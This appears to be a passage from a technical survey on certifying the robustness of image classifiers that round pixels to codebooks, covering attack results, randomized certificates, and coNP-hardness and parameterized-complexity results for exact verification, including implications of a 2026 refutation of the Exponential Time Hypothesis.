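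Every fixed codebook with at least two codewords fails on some image at ε = 1. One such image has several pixels of a grey that lies at the midpoint between two neighbouring codewords, rounded down to a whole step if necessary. The attacker brightens all but one of these pixels by one step, and pixels that had the same colour now round to different codewords.

"Fails" here means that a group of equal pixels splits up, which need not change the label. A fixed codebook can contain all 256 values, which leaves every image unchanged. If F begins with the per-image rule, the whole system is then as robust as before. The theorem therefore compares two ways of rounding, and does not prove that every system with a fixed codebook is vulnerable. This system is also a less trivial example of a huge family without an adversarial member. For a digit with the greys 50 and 200, a budget of 30 steps and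 all 256 values as codewords, the exact family has 61⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 5 × 10¹³⁹⁹ members, and the per-image rule turns them all into the same digit.

#### The attacker's influence on the codebook

Choosing the codebook from the attacked image weakens the guarantee, because the attacker can move the boundary. For a digit with two greys a distance w apart, a fixed boundary halfway between them withstands any budget below w/2, twice the limit for the per-image rule. On black-and-white digits, the per-image guarantee extends only to a quarter of the pixel scale, so it does not cover the usual MNIST budget of ε = 0.3.

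The exact family is also no longer a simple product. For example, if an image has four pixels at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and ε = 0.15, no pixel can switch groups when the boundary is fixed at 0.5. Under the per-image rule, the attacker can darken the lightest pixel to 0.85, which moves the boundary to 0.425, and brighten the second pixel to 0.45, which puts it in the light group. Alternatively, the attacker can brighten the darkest pixel to 0.15, which moves the boundary to 0.575, and darken the third pixel to 0.55, which puts it in the dark group.

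Each of the two middle pixels can therefore be dark or light, and a product would contain all four combinations. But the second pixel cannot be light while the third is dark, because the second is at most 0.45 and the third is at least 0.55. That leaves three possible combinations, so the product is only an outer family.

For this simple rule, a certifier can still split the work into cases. Fixing the darkest and lightest values of the attacked image also determines the boundary, and the certifier can then treat the remaining choices almost as a product. With stored values and a budget of 8 steps, there are at most 17 × 17 = 289 such pairs. The exact family is the union of the resulting sets, each of which may still be exponentially large. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues use a version of k-means whose codebook depends on many pixels through repeated averaging, so no such short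 list is available.

#### Results under attack

The practical version of the defence computes colours from a small copy of the image and discards any within 3ε of one it has already accepted. An optional step first blurs areas without strong edges to undo some of the attack. The table gives accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks for networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, RESISC45 satellite images, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attack budget was 4/255 for Imagenette and about 8/255 for the others.

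| Defence | CIFAR-10 | RESISC45 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 51.7% | 43.9% | 76.0% |
| Fixed codebook, not retrained | 52.9% | 46.3% | 78.7% |
| Per-image codebook, retrained | 50.1% | 45.2% | 79.9% |
| Per-image codebook and blur, retrained | 52.0% | 53.3% | 80.7% |

On CIFAR-10, per-image codebooks do not help against these attacks. On RESISC45, the large gain appears only when they are combined with blurring, which gave 41.4% on its own. The full defence did much better against ℓ2 attacks, raising accuracy from 20.2% to 38.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.1% to 52.4% on RESISC45. Square Attack revealed no large weakness that the main attack had missed, but it lowered the 53.3% on RESISC45 to 50.6% on a sample of 500 images. The theorem does not apply to these photographs, so the results are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

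### Certificates without clusters

A per-image codebook can come with a certificate if the rounding is random. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, choose codewords from a random sample of the image's own pixels after adding noise to them. They then add noise to every pixel and round it to the nearest codeword. An attack changes the probabilities of the possible rounded images, and they bound this change by

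s·q·ε²/(2τ²) + Σ (over pixels i) D_i.

Here s is the number of sampled pixels, q the number of colour channels and τ the strength of the noise on the sample. The first term bounds the attacker's influence on the codebook, and each D_i bounds their influence on the rounding of pixel i once the codebook is fixed. The whole expression bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The classifier's margin is the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong one. If the expression is less than half the square of this margin, the correct label remains the most probable under any attack. Running the system many times and taking the most frequent answer then gives that label with high probability.

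This certificate does not require enumeration, but it is very weak for large photographs. On ImageNet it gave useful results only for ε below a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale. As Zhang and Liang explain, the bound becomes loose because it adds up the D_i over so many pixels. The codebook term is not the obstacle, since with their settings it is about 0.15 at a budget of one full step, and the limit is 0.5 for a margin of 1. Under attack at one full step, the system still had 56.0% accuracy, so there is a wide gap between what they could certify and what their attack could break.

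They also tested how much the choice of codebook matters, using a smoothed version of the defence. With eight fixed colours instead of colours from the image, accuracy under attack fell from 60.3% to 51.7% at one step and from 30.5% to 15.9% at four steps. This is better evidence for per-image codebooks than the CIFAR-10 results above, although the fixed colours were evenly spaced rather than fitted to the data.

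Exact certification has also succeeded on data without clusters, when F has a structure that a solver can use. Jia and Rinard obtained exact results for binarised networks on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), Kresse, Yu and colleagues studied networks in which every unit computes a logical operation on two bits. They used tables with 7 to 16 columns, such as credit records, and sorted each numerical column into at most 20 ranges. A Boolean satisfiability solver then checked all pairs of similar inputs at once, instead of the neighbourhood of one input. In tests of whether changing a person's gender or ethnicity could alter a confident answer, the solver finished within eight hours for every dataset except German Credit, which has 16 columns. On that dataset, it ran out of time for networks with more than 100 units per layer.

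## Why exact certification is intractable in the worst case

No algorithm can certify robustness exactly for every network in polynomial time unless P = NP, even when the networks have only one hidden layer and the codebook has only two codewords. Solvers have still settled some very large families by using the structure of the base classifier F.

### The decision problem

An instance consists of a neural network F with rational weights, a label y and, for each of the n pixels, a list R_i of reachable codewords. The question is:

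Does F(u) = y hold for every u in R_1 × R_2 × … × R_n?

For greyscale images, computing the lists is quick, so a fast algorithm for this problem would certify the images quickly as well.

The problem is in coNP, because any member u that F mislabels proves that the answer is "no". This proof is short, since it consists of n codewords from the lists, and we can check it by looking up each u_i in R_i and running F once.

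### From a formula to a network

To prove that the problem is also coNP-hard, we can turn any logical formula of a standard form into a network. The formula is true if all of its clauses are true, and a clause is true if at least one of its literals is true. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as "a" or "not a". Boolean satisfiability remains NP-complete for these formulas, even if no clause has more than three literals.

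The network uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which outputs t if t is positive and 0 otherwise.

1. Give each variable one pixel with the reachable codewords 0 (false) and 1 (true). The members of the family are then exactly the possible assignments.
2. Give each clause one hidden unit, which computes ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's literals). The literal "a" has the value a, and "not a" has the value 1 − a.
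3. Compute a score of 1/2 minus the sum of all hidden units. F outputs a wrong label if the score is positive, and y otherwise.

If all the literals in a clause are false, their sum is 0 and the unit outputs 1. If at least one is true, the sum is 1 or more and the unit outputs 0. The hidden units' outputs therefore add up to the number of failed clauses, and the score is positive only if no clause fails.

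For the formula (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c), the network's three hidden units are ReLU(1 − a − b), ReLU(a − c) and ReLU(b + c − 1).

| a | b | c | ReLU(1 − a − b) | ReLU(a − c) | ReLU(b + c − 1) | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | y |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | y |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | y |
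| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | y |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | y |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | y |

Two assignments satisfy the formula, and F mislabels exactly those two images. If we add the clauses (a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c), the network gains the units ReLU(b − a − c) and ReLU(a + c − b − 1). The first outputs 1 only when (a, b, c) = (0, 1, 0), and the second only when (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 1). All eight scores are then −1/2, so F is robust on this family, and the five-clause formula has no satisfying assignment.

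In general, every member of the family receives the label y if and only if no assignment satisfies the formula. Deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment is coNP-complete, and the network can be built in polynomial time, so exact certification is coNP-complete too. The hardness comes from formulas with three literals per clause, since fast algorithms exist for formulas with at most two, such as the three-clause example.

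These families arise from real images and budgets. With the codewords 0 and 1 and ε = 0.2, a perturbation can make a pixel at 0.4 or 0.6 round to either codeword. We can choose between 0.4 and 0.6 for each pixel so that the unaltered image, once rounded, fails the first clause. In the example, three pixels at 0.4 round to 0, 0, 0, which fails (a or b). F then labels the unaltered image correctly, so the problem remains hard even if we already know that this label is correct.

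Therefore, unless P = NP, every sound certification algorithm that runs in polynomial time fails to certify some robust images. Some robust images may not even have a short proof of robustness checkable in polynomial time. If they all did, NP would equal coNP, and most researchers believe that the two classes differ.

### What the codebook contributes

Suppose we remove the rounding from the five-clause example, so the attacker can feed any values between 0 and 1 directly to F. At a = b = c = 1/2, none of the five units has a positive argument, so the score is 1/2 and F outputs a wrong label even though no assignment satisfies the formula. The same happens for any formula in which each clause has at least two literals, because two literals with the value 1/2 add up to 1. Without the rounding, the translation therefore produces a non-robust network whether or not the formula is satisfiable,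 so it doesn't prove that certification is hard.

A proof for continuous inputs therefore needs extra parts that force every variable to 0 or 1, and the first attempt got them wrong. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper about a verifier for ReLU networks, studied a closely related problem: given linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, does some input satisfy both? They began with inputs of 0 and 1 and used the same clause units. To allow every value between 0 and 1, they then added for each variable x the expression

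max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ),

where δ is a very small number, and required the result to lie between 0 and δ. They believed that only values of x within δ of 0 or 1 would meet this requirement. But x = 1/2 gives exactly 0, which is allowed.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out the error and proved that every x between 0 and 1 passes the test. They replaced it with

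ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is the distance of x from 1/2, minus 1/2. This is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the construction in a slightly different way in an extended version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the half of the proof that places the problem in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the evidence, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they had not proved that a short input always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once these states are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find the input in polynomial time. This difficulty doesn't arise with a codebook, because the evidence is a list of codewords from the instance.

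#### One hidden layer with continuous inputs

In a later version of the proof, Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, needed only one hidden layer. For n variables, their network computes

Σ (over variables i) |x_i − 1/2| − Σ (over clauses) ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's literals).

Each distance takes two ReLU units. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every variable is 0 or 1, and the second is 0 only if no clause fails, so the output can equal n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The network for the five-clause example has 11 hidden units, six of which only force the variables to 0 or 1. With a codebook, T restricts the variables to those values, so five units are enough. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) extends this kind of construction to produce 96 test problems for verifiers, which also have one hidden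 unit per clause and two per variable.

An output of exactly n/2 does not determine a label until we choose a threshold. We can choose one by showing that the output is at most n/2 − 1 when the formula is unsatisfiable, assuming that no clause mentions the same variable twice. Given any input x, we round each x_i to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and let d_i be the distance that x_i moves.

- The first sum equals n/2 minus the sum of all the d_i.
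- The rounded assignment fails at least one clause. At x, the literals of that clause have the values d_i of its variables, so its unit outputs at least 1 minus the sum of those d_i.

Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves at most n/2 − 1. A classifier that outputs a wrong label when the sum exceeds n/2 − 1/2 is therefore robust within ε = 1/2 of the plain grey image if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. This makes certification coNP-hard with one hidden layer, even without rounding.

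Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, had already shown that deciding this form of robustness under an ℓ∞ budget is coNP-complete for ReLU networks and in coNP for any piecewise linear activation function. The hardness proof uses the problem of deciding whether two networks compute the same function, and it places no limit on the attacker's budget.

#### When rounding makes the problem harder

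Rounding simplifies the proof, but it can also make certification harder. Sälzer and Lange proved that the continuous problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded, because a program can try every combination of on and off states. When inputs are rounded to two codewords per pixel, the problem is hard even with two ReLU units.

Suppose each pixel is 0 or 1, and the network adds up the pixels with whole-number weights. It then uses two ReLU units to compute the distance between this sum and a whole-number target, and subtracts that distance from 1/2 to get a score. If the network outputs a wrong label exactly when the score is positive, it mislabels an allowed input if and only if the weights of the pixels set to 1 add up to the target. Deciding whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete if the numbers can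 have many digits.

With weights 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 7, no choice of 0s and 1s reaches the target, so F is robust on the discretised family. With continuous values, the attacker can set the first pixel to 1, the second to 0.8 and the third to 0, which gives 3 + 4 = 7. Fractional values make the attacker stronger here and the attack easy to find.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, found a related effect for backdoors. A backdoor trigger is a patch of pixels that makes a network output a chosen label whatever the rest of the image contains. If the patch can use only a finite list of values, deciding whether a trigger exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that ask whether some choice works against every response, and most researchers believe it is larger than both NP and coNP.

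Wurm's network computes "a" as 2(z − 1/2) and "not a" as 2(1/2 − z), each limited to the range from 0 to 1, where z is the pixel. At z = 1/2 both literals are false, which is impossible under any true-or-false assignment. A patch with real values can use this state, and Wurm gives a small network that has a real-valued trigger but none made of 0s and 1s. Whether the real-valued problem is equally hard remains open.

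### Binarised networks

Restricting the weights and signals to two values does not remove the hardness. In a binarised network, each unit adds up its inputs and outputs +1 if the sum is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, proved that checking such networks is NP-complete, already with one layer. For example, they translated the clause (x₃ or not x₅ or x₆) into a unit that computes the sign of

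−x₃ + x₅ − x₆ − 2,

with +1 for true and −1 for false. If all three literals are false, the sum is 1 and the unit outputs +1. If at least one is true, the sum is −1 or lower and the unit outputs −1.

Their theorem concerns whether any input makes every clause unit output −1, which is the undesired combination. This differs slightly from robustness, because the network itself never combines the clauses into a single label.

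Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, included that step in the network. Each clause unit outputs +1 if its clause is true and −1 otherwise. A final unit subtracts L − 1 from the sum of the L clause outputs and returns the sign of the result. That result is L − (L − 1) = 1 if every clause is true, and a single false clause lowers it to −1. Deciding whether some input makes the network output +1 is therefore NP-complete.

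They then considered an attacker who covers a rectangular window of the image and can give each pixel in it any value from 0 to 255. In their construction, the window covers the whole image, and the first layer discretises each pixel to one of two codewords by comparing it with 127.5. The attacker can choose either codeword for each pixel, so the rest of the network can receive any assignment of codewords to pixels. They proved that deciding whether such an attack can change the label is NP-complete. Certifying that no such attack can change it is therefore coNP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the attacker has to fill the window with a single colour.

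The result is not in doubt, but part of their proof is too narrow. To show that the problem is in NP, they use a list of +1s and −1s as the evidence. This works for a network whose first layer thresholds each pixel separately, but other binarised networks may take weighted sums of the original pixel values. For those, the evidence has to include the position of the window and the values in it, which is easy if pixels are whole numbers. If pixels are real-valued, Sälzer and Lange's on-off argument can be adapted by recording which first-layer units output +1.

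### Counting the misclassified members

An exact certificate shows only whether F mislabels any member of the family. We might also want to know how many it mislabels, since dividing this number by the size of the family gives the probability that F mislabels a random member.

In the construction for ReLU networks, each satisfying assignment of the formula corresponds to one mislabelled member. Counting mislabelled members is therefore at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments, which is the standard complete problem for #P. This class contains the problems of counting the pieces of evidence for a "yes" answer to an NP problem. A mislabelled member is such a piece of evidence, so counting mislabelled members is also in #P and is therefore #P-complete.

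An exact count of F's errors determines whether F is robust, because F is robust if and only if the count is 0. But counting can be hard even where certification is easy. For formulas with at most two literals per clause, fast algorithms decide satisfiability, but counting the satisfying assignments is still #P-complete. So if we built a large network from two-literal clauses, like the one in the table, we could certify it quickly but could not expect to count its errors quickly.

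Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found the same contrast in a much simpler classifier, which adds up one term per input feature and compares the total with a threshold. If each feature has a fixed short list of possible values, checking whether every combination receives the same label takes polynomial time, because it only requires comparing the smallest and largest possible totals with the threshold. Counting the combinations that receive a given label is #P-complete, but becomes tractable if the weights are small whole numbers, as in subset sum.

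The share of mislabelled members is easy to estimate by sampling. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 random members are enough to get within one percentage point with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the family. This estimate is of little use for certification, because a single mislabelled member matters. If F mislabels one member of a family of 2⁴⁷, a sample of 26,500 has about a one in five billion chance of containing it.

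### What this implies for trained networks

The hard networks in these proofs get their weights from formulas, not from training. Sälzer and Lange argue that the conditions for hardness are "easily met in practical applications", since the problem stays hard with one hidden layer, and also with only three values for the weights and offsets. This rules out a fast general method that relies only on such restrictions. But it doesn't show that training tends to produce hard networks, because networks with the same layout and the same set of weight values can differ greatly in how hard they are to check.

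Trained networks have often been much easier to check than the worst case. Katz and colleagues applied their verifier to 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. Trying every combination of on and off states would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases for each network. For one safety property, the verifier completed proofs for 41 of the networks with about 1.5 million case splits in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

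Cheng and colleagues obtained similarly mixed results with binarised networks. They asked whether any black-and-white image could make a digit classifier with 300 hidden units give two classes a score of at least 90% at the same time. A satisfiability solver took about a minute to prove that none of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images could. At 60% such an image exists, but the solver took almost 11 minutes to find one. For a larger network that recognises traffic signs, the solver finished at 95% but reached the 90-minute limit at 60%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that 60% is close to the point where the answer changes from "yes" to "no", which would make the search especially difficult.

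Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian that exact verification of ReLU networks remains hard even when small random noise is added to every weight and offset. No algorithm can verify these noisy networks exactly in expected polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. However, the noise is added to networks chosen to be difficult, and trained networks are not chosen that way.

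The problem is also hard only when many pixels can change. The construction uses one changeable pixel for each variable, and if an image has only a few, enumeration can easily check every combination of their values. The proofs apply to methods that must handle every network as the number of changeable pixels grows, and they do not show how much faster than enumeration such a method could be.

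## How far an exact method could beat full enumeration

Exact certification takes more than polynomial time in the worst case unless P = NP, but an exact method could still be much faster than running the base classifier F on every member of the family. How much faster depends first on whether the method can read F's weights.

### Methods that only query the classifier

Suppose a method's only access to F is to send it images and read the labels. The family has N members, and F gives all of them the correct label y. If the method certifies the image after fewer than N queries, there is some member u it has not queried. Let F′ be a classifier that mislabels u and agrees with F everywhere else. F′ would give the same answer to every query, so the method would also certify the image for F′, which is wrong because F′ mislabels u. A sound and complete method must therefore query all N members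 before certifying the image. This argument does not depend on any unproved assumption.

Choosing the queries at random helps very little. A method that only has to be right with probability 2/3 for every classifier must still accept F with probability at least 2/3 and F′ with probability at most 1/3. It can tell them apart only by querying u, so when it runs on F, it must query u with probability at least 1/3. The same holds for every other member of the family, so the expected number of queries is at least N/3, or about 4.7 × 10¹³ for a family of 2⁴⁷ images.

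The classifiers in this argument are very simple. With the codewords 0 and 1, a single ReLU unit can pick out u by counting the changeable pixels that agree with u and subtracting m − 1, where m is the number of changeable pixels. The unit outputs 1 at u and 0 at every other member. A method that reads the weights can find u immediately, without running F.

### The number of changeable pixels as a parameter

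Now suppose the method can read the weights. If the codebook has a fixed number k of codewords, enumeration takes at most kᵐ polynomial-time runs of F. Exact certification is then fixed-parameter tractable in m, since the exponential factor depends only on m.

If the codebook can grow with the input, kᵐ no longer has the required form, because the exponent rises with m, although enumeration still takes polynomial time for each fixed m. A better algorithm probably cannot avoid this growth, because certification is at least as hard as a well-known graph problem.

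A clique is a set of pairwise adjacent vertices in a graph. In the multicoloured clique problem, every vertex has one of m colours, and the question is whether there is a clique with exactly one vertex of each colour. The class W[1] contains the problems that reduce to finding a clique of a given size, where that size depends only on the original parameter. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] reduces to it in this way. Most researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, an assumption written FPT ≠ W[1]. The multicoloured clique problem is W[1]-hard in the number of colours.

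We can turn any such graph into a network. Suppose each colour has q vertices, numbered from 0 to q − 1.

1. Give each colour one pixel, and use a codebook of q evenly spaced codewords. The codeword j/(q − 1) stands for vertex j of that colour.
2. For each pair of colours, combine the chosen vertices i and j into the number s = q·i + j. With q = 10, vertices 3 and 7 give 37, so s identifies the pair.
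3. For each edge between these two colours, let t be its number, and use three hidden units to compute ReLU(s − t + 1) − 2·ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(s − t − 1). This is 1 if s = t and 0 at every other whole number.
4. Add up these results for all edges and subtract m(m − 1)/2 − 1/2. F outputs a wrong label if the total is positive, and y otherwise.

The sum in step 4 counts how many of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of chosen vertices are adjacent, so the total is positive only if every pair is adjacent. If every pixel is at 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the attacker can choose any vertex of each colour, and F is robust if and only if the graph has no multicoloured clique. An exact method that ran in time f(m) times a polynomial would therefore imply FPT = W[1]. The reduction also works with a small budget if the codewords all lie in a short interval of the scale.

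However, kᵐ is not the best possible time for these clique networks. Nešetřil and Poljak found in 1985 that matrix multiplication can lower the exponent from m to about ωm/3, where ω < 3 is the exponent of the time needed to multiply two large matrices. According to *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), a recent algorithm is faster still for cliques of some fixed sizes.

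Other networks seem to leave almost no room for improvement. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) studies the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether we can pick one vector from each of m lists of k binary vectors so that, at every position, at least one of the picks has a 0. A network can check this if each pixel picks a vector from one list. The first hidden layer converts the codewords into bits, and the second has one unit per position, which outputs 1 if all the picks have a 1 there. F outputs a wrong label if none of these units is active.

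With vectors of length proportional to log k, the network has only about mk units. A long-standing conjecture is that no algorithm solves this problem in k^(m−ε) steps for any ε > 0 and any fixed m ≥ 2 when the vector length is a large enough multiple of log k. An exact certifier taking k^(m−ε) steps in total on these networks would refute the conjecture, which is open even for two lists. Chukhin proved a version for constant-depth circuits, with somewhat longer vectors.

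### Continuous inputs are harder

Without a codebook, a verifier can list the regions in which a ReLU network is linear, instead of the inputs, and solve a linear program in each. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane. With d inputs and n units in that layer, these hyperplanes divide the input space into at most about nᵈ regions. For ten inputs and 1,000 units, there can be about 2.7 × 10²³ regions. With a codebook that has two codewords per pixel, ten pixels give only 1,024 images, however many units the network has.

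This difference is probably unavoidable. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network with d real inputs ever gives a positive output is W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer. With h hidden layers, the problem is W[h]-hard, and the classes W[1], W[2] and so on probably become harder at each step. A fixed codebook keeps the problem fixed-parameter tractable at any depth.

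Their proof for one hidden layer also uses the multicoloured clique problem, with one real input per colour. They number the vertices so that every pair has a different sum, which lets the sum of two inputs identify an edge. The network also needs three extra units per vertex to favour inputs close to the vertex numbers, but a codebook makes these units unnecessary. In all their networks, if any input gives a positive output, some whole-number input does too, so their results for deeper networks also apply to codebooks that can grow.

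If the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single real input. One real number can encode many choices in its digits, and successive layers can extract them one at a time. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that four units per layer are enough. The proof encodes an assignment of truth values as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between numbers that start with different digits. The output of a ReLU network cannot jump from one value to another, but it can change gradually across these gaps.

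An attacker can also choose real numbers that do not encode any assignment. Bournez and colleagues rule these out with a two-unit-wide subnetwork whose output is 0 only very close to one of the 2ⁿ valid encodings of n truth values. With one unit per layer, verification takes polynomial time. The cases of two and three units are open. A month later, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved NP-completeness at the same width for boxes of four real inputs in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. They also proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a network, applied repeatedly to its own output, ever reaches a given region.

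Certifying a single discretised pixel takes only k runs of F, whatever the width and depth. If the instance lists its codewords, k is at most the size of the instance, but if it gives only the number of evenly spaced levels, k can be exponentially large. With 4ⁿ + 1 levels, the codebook contains every encoding of n truth values, and one pixel is enough to make certification coNP-hard. This hardly matters in practice, because an 8-bit pixel can encode only about four truth values this way.

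### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers relied for decades on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, to estimate how fast the running time for an NP-hard problem must grow. It states that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2ᶜⁿ steps for formulas with n variables and at most three literals per clause. Since the translation from formulas to networks uses one pixel per variable, ETH implied that exact certification of an m-pixel input takes at least about 2ᶜᵐ steps.

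ETH is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, and Anthropic released its own shortly afterwards. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier without human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, summarised the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed limit on the length of clauses, the new algorithm takes

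2^( O(n · log log n / √(log n)) )

steps, times a polynomial. It also counts the satisfying assignments. For networks built from such formulas, it can therefore count the mislabelled members of the family in the same time.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the algorithm with the formula (a or b) and (b or c), which has five satisfying assignments. Because the two clauses share b, we cannot count the solutions of each separately and multiply. The algorithm replaces b in the second clause with (1 − T)·b + T·c, where T is an adjustable number. The count then becomes 5 − 2T, which gives the true answer at T = 0. At T = 1 the second clause no longer contains b, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the slope, −2, we can recover 5. For large formulas, the count is a polynomial in T of higher degree, and the algorithm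 reconstructs it from its values at a few choices of T for which the formula nearly splits into small parts.

#### No practical speed-up

The new bound divides the exponent n by √(ln n)/ln ln n, up to a constant factor. This divisor is about 1.4 for 784 variables and only 2.6 for 10⁸⁰ variables. If the constant multiplies the exponent by 2, the bound is below 2ⁿ only when n exceeds about 10³². If it multiplies the exponent by 3, n must exceed about 10¹²⁶.

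OpenAI did not state the constant, so Dias and Lima extracted it from the proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees an improvement over trying all assignments only if the number of variables plus clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. The algorithm might do better than its guarantee, and later versions may have smaller constants. But *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) also describes the new algorithms as unlikely to be practical. They do not change what is feasible for an image of a digit with 47 changeable pixels.

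#### Lower bounds that lost their premise

Froese and colleagues had used ETH to prove that listing the linear regions is essentially optimal, because no algorithm could have an exponent that grows more slowly than d. They posted the extended version of their paper in September 2026, a month before the refutation. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) uses ETH to prove a similar bound on the time needed to compute how sensitive certain networks are to small changes in the input.

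These bounds no longer have a proof, but they may still be true. They come from a bound on finding cliques. Chukhin notes that nobody knows how to use the new algorithms to find cliques of size k in time f(k)·n^(o(k)), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. The W[1]-hardness and NP-hardness results in both papers do not depend on ETH, so they are unaffected.

### What still limits exact certification

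The new algorithms require a fixed limit on clause length, but the translation into networks does not, because its hidden units can handle clauses of any length. An exact method that certified every ReLU network with one hidden layer in 2^((1−δ)m) steps, times a polynomial in the network's size, would therefore solve satisfiability for unrestricted formulas in 2^((1−δ)n) steps, times a polynomial in the formula's length. Cygan and colleagues conjectured in 2012 that no algorithm can do this for any constant δ > 0. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) lists the conjecture as still open after the refutation of ETH.

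Splitting long clauses into short ones requires new variables, which can raise the number of variables to roughly L, the total number of literals in the formula. The new algorithms then take 2^(O(L/√(log L))) steps, which can be far more than 2ⁿ. For example, a formula with n = 100 variables and 10,000 clauses of 50 literals each has L = 500,000. Encoding a trained network as a formula causes the same problem, because the formula needs variables for the hidden units as well as the pixels.

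Some networks can still be certified in far fewer than 2ᵐ steps. Subset sum, the problem behind the hard networks with only two ReLU units, takes about 2^(m/2) steps for m numbers. To certify such a network with m = 47, we can split the pixels into groups of 23 and 24 and list the possible sums for each group, about 25 million in total instead of 2⁴⁷. We then sort one list and, for each sum in the other, search the sorted list for the number that would bring the total to the target. Fortnow points out that the new satisfiability algorithms do not improve on 2^(m/2) here, because translating the problem into short clauses adds too many variables.

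#### Replacement hypotheses

The conjecture of Cygan and colleagues is a strong assumption because it rules out any constant saving in the exponent. Weaker assumptions rule out only larger savings. In the table, δ and ε are any positive constants, and each running time also includes a factor polynomial in the network's size.

| Time to certify every network exactly | Assumption it would refute |
|---|---|
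| 2^((1−δ)m), two codewords | Conjecture of Cygan and colleagues |
| 2^(o(m)), two codewords, with computable cutoffs | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| 2^(O(m^(1−ε))), two codewords | Satisfiability Hypothesis |
| 2^(o(m log m)), m codewords | k × k Clique Hypothesis |
| Polynomial, two codewords | P ≠ NP |

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains the second row. Suppose we are looking for a clique in a graph with c colours and q vertices per colour. With two codewords, we can write each vertex number in binary using log₂ q pixels per colour, so m = c·log₂ q. If a certifier's exponent is at most m/c, its exponential factor is at most 2^(log₂ q) = q, which is polynomial. An exponent that grows more slowly than m eventually falls below m/c. If we can compute this cutoff, the remaining cases have an m below a limit that depends only on c. The certifier would therefore find cliques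 in fixed-parameter time. The new satisfiability algorithms do not achieve this, because ruling out a pair of non-adjacent vertices takes a clause of 2·log₂ q literals, whose length grows with the graph.

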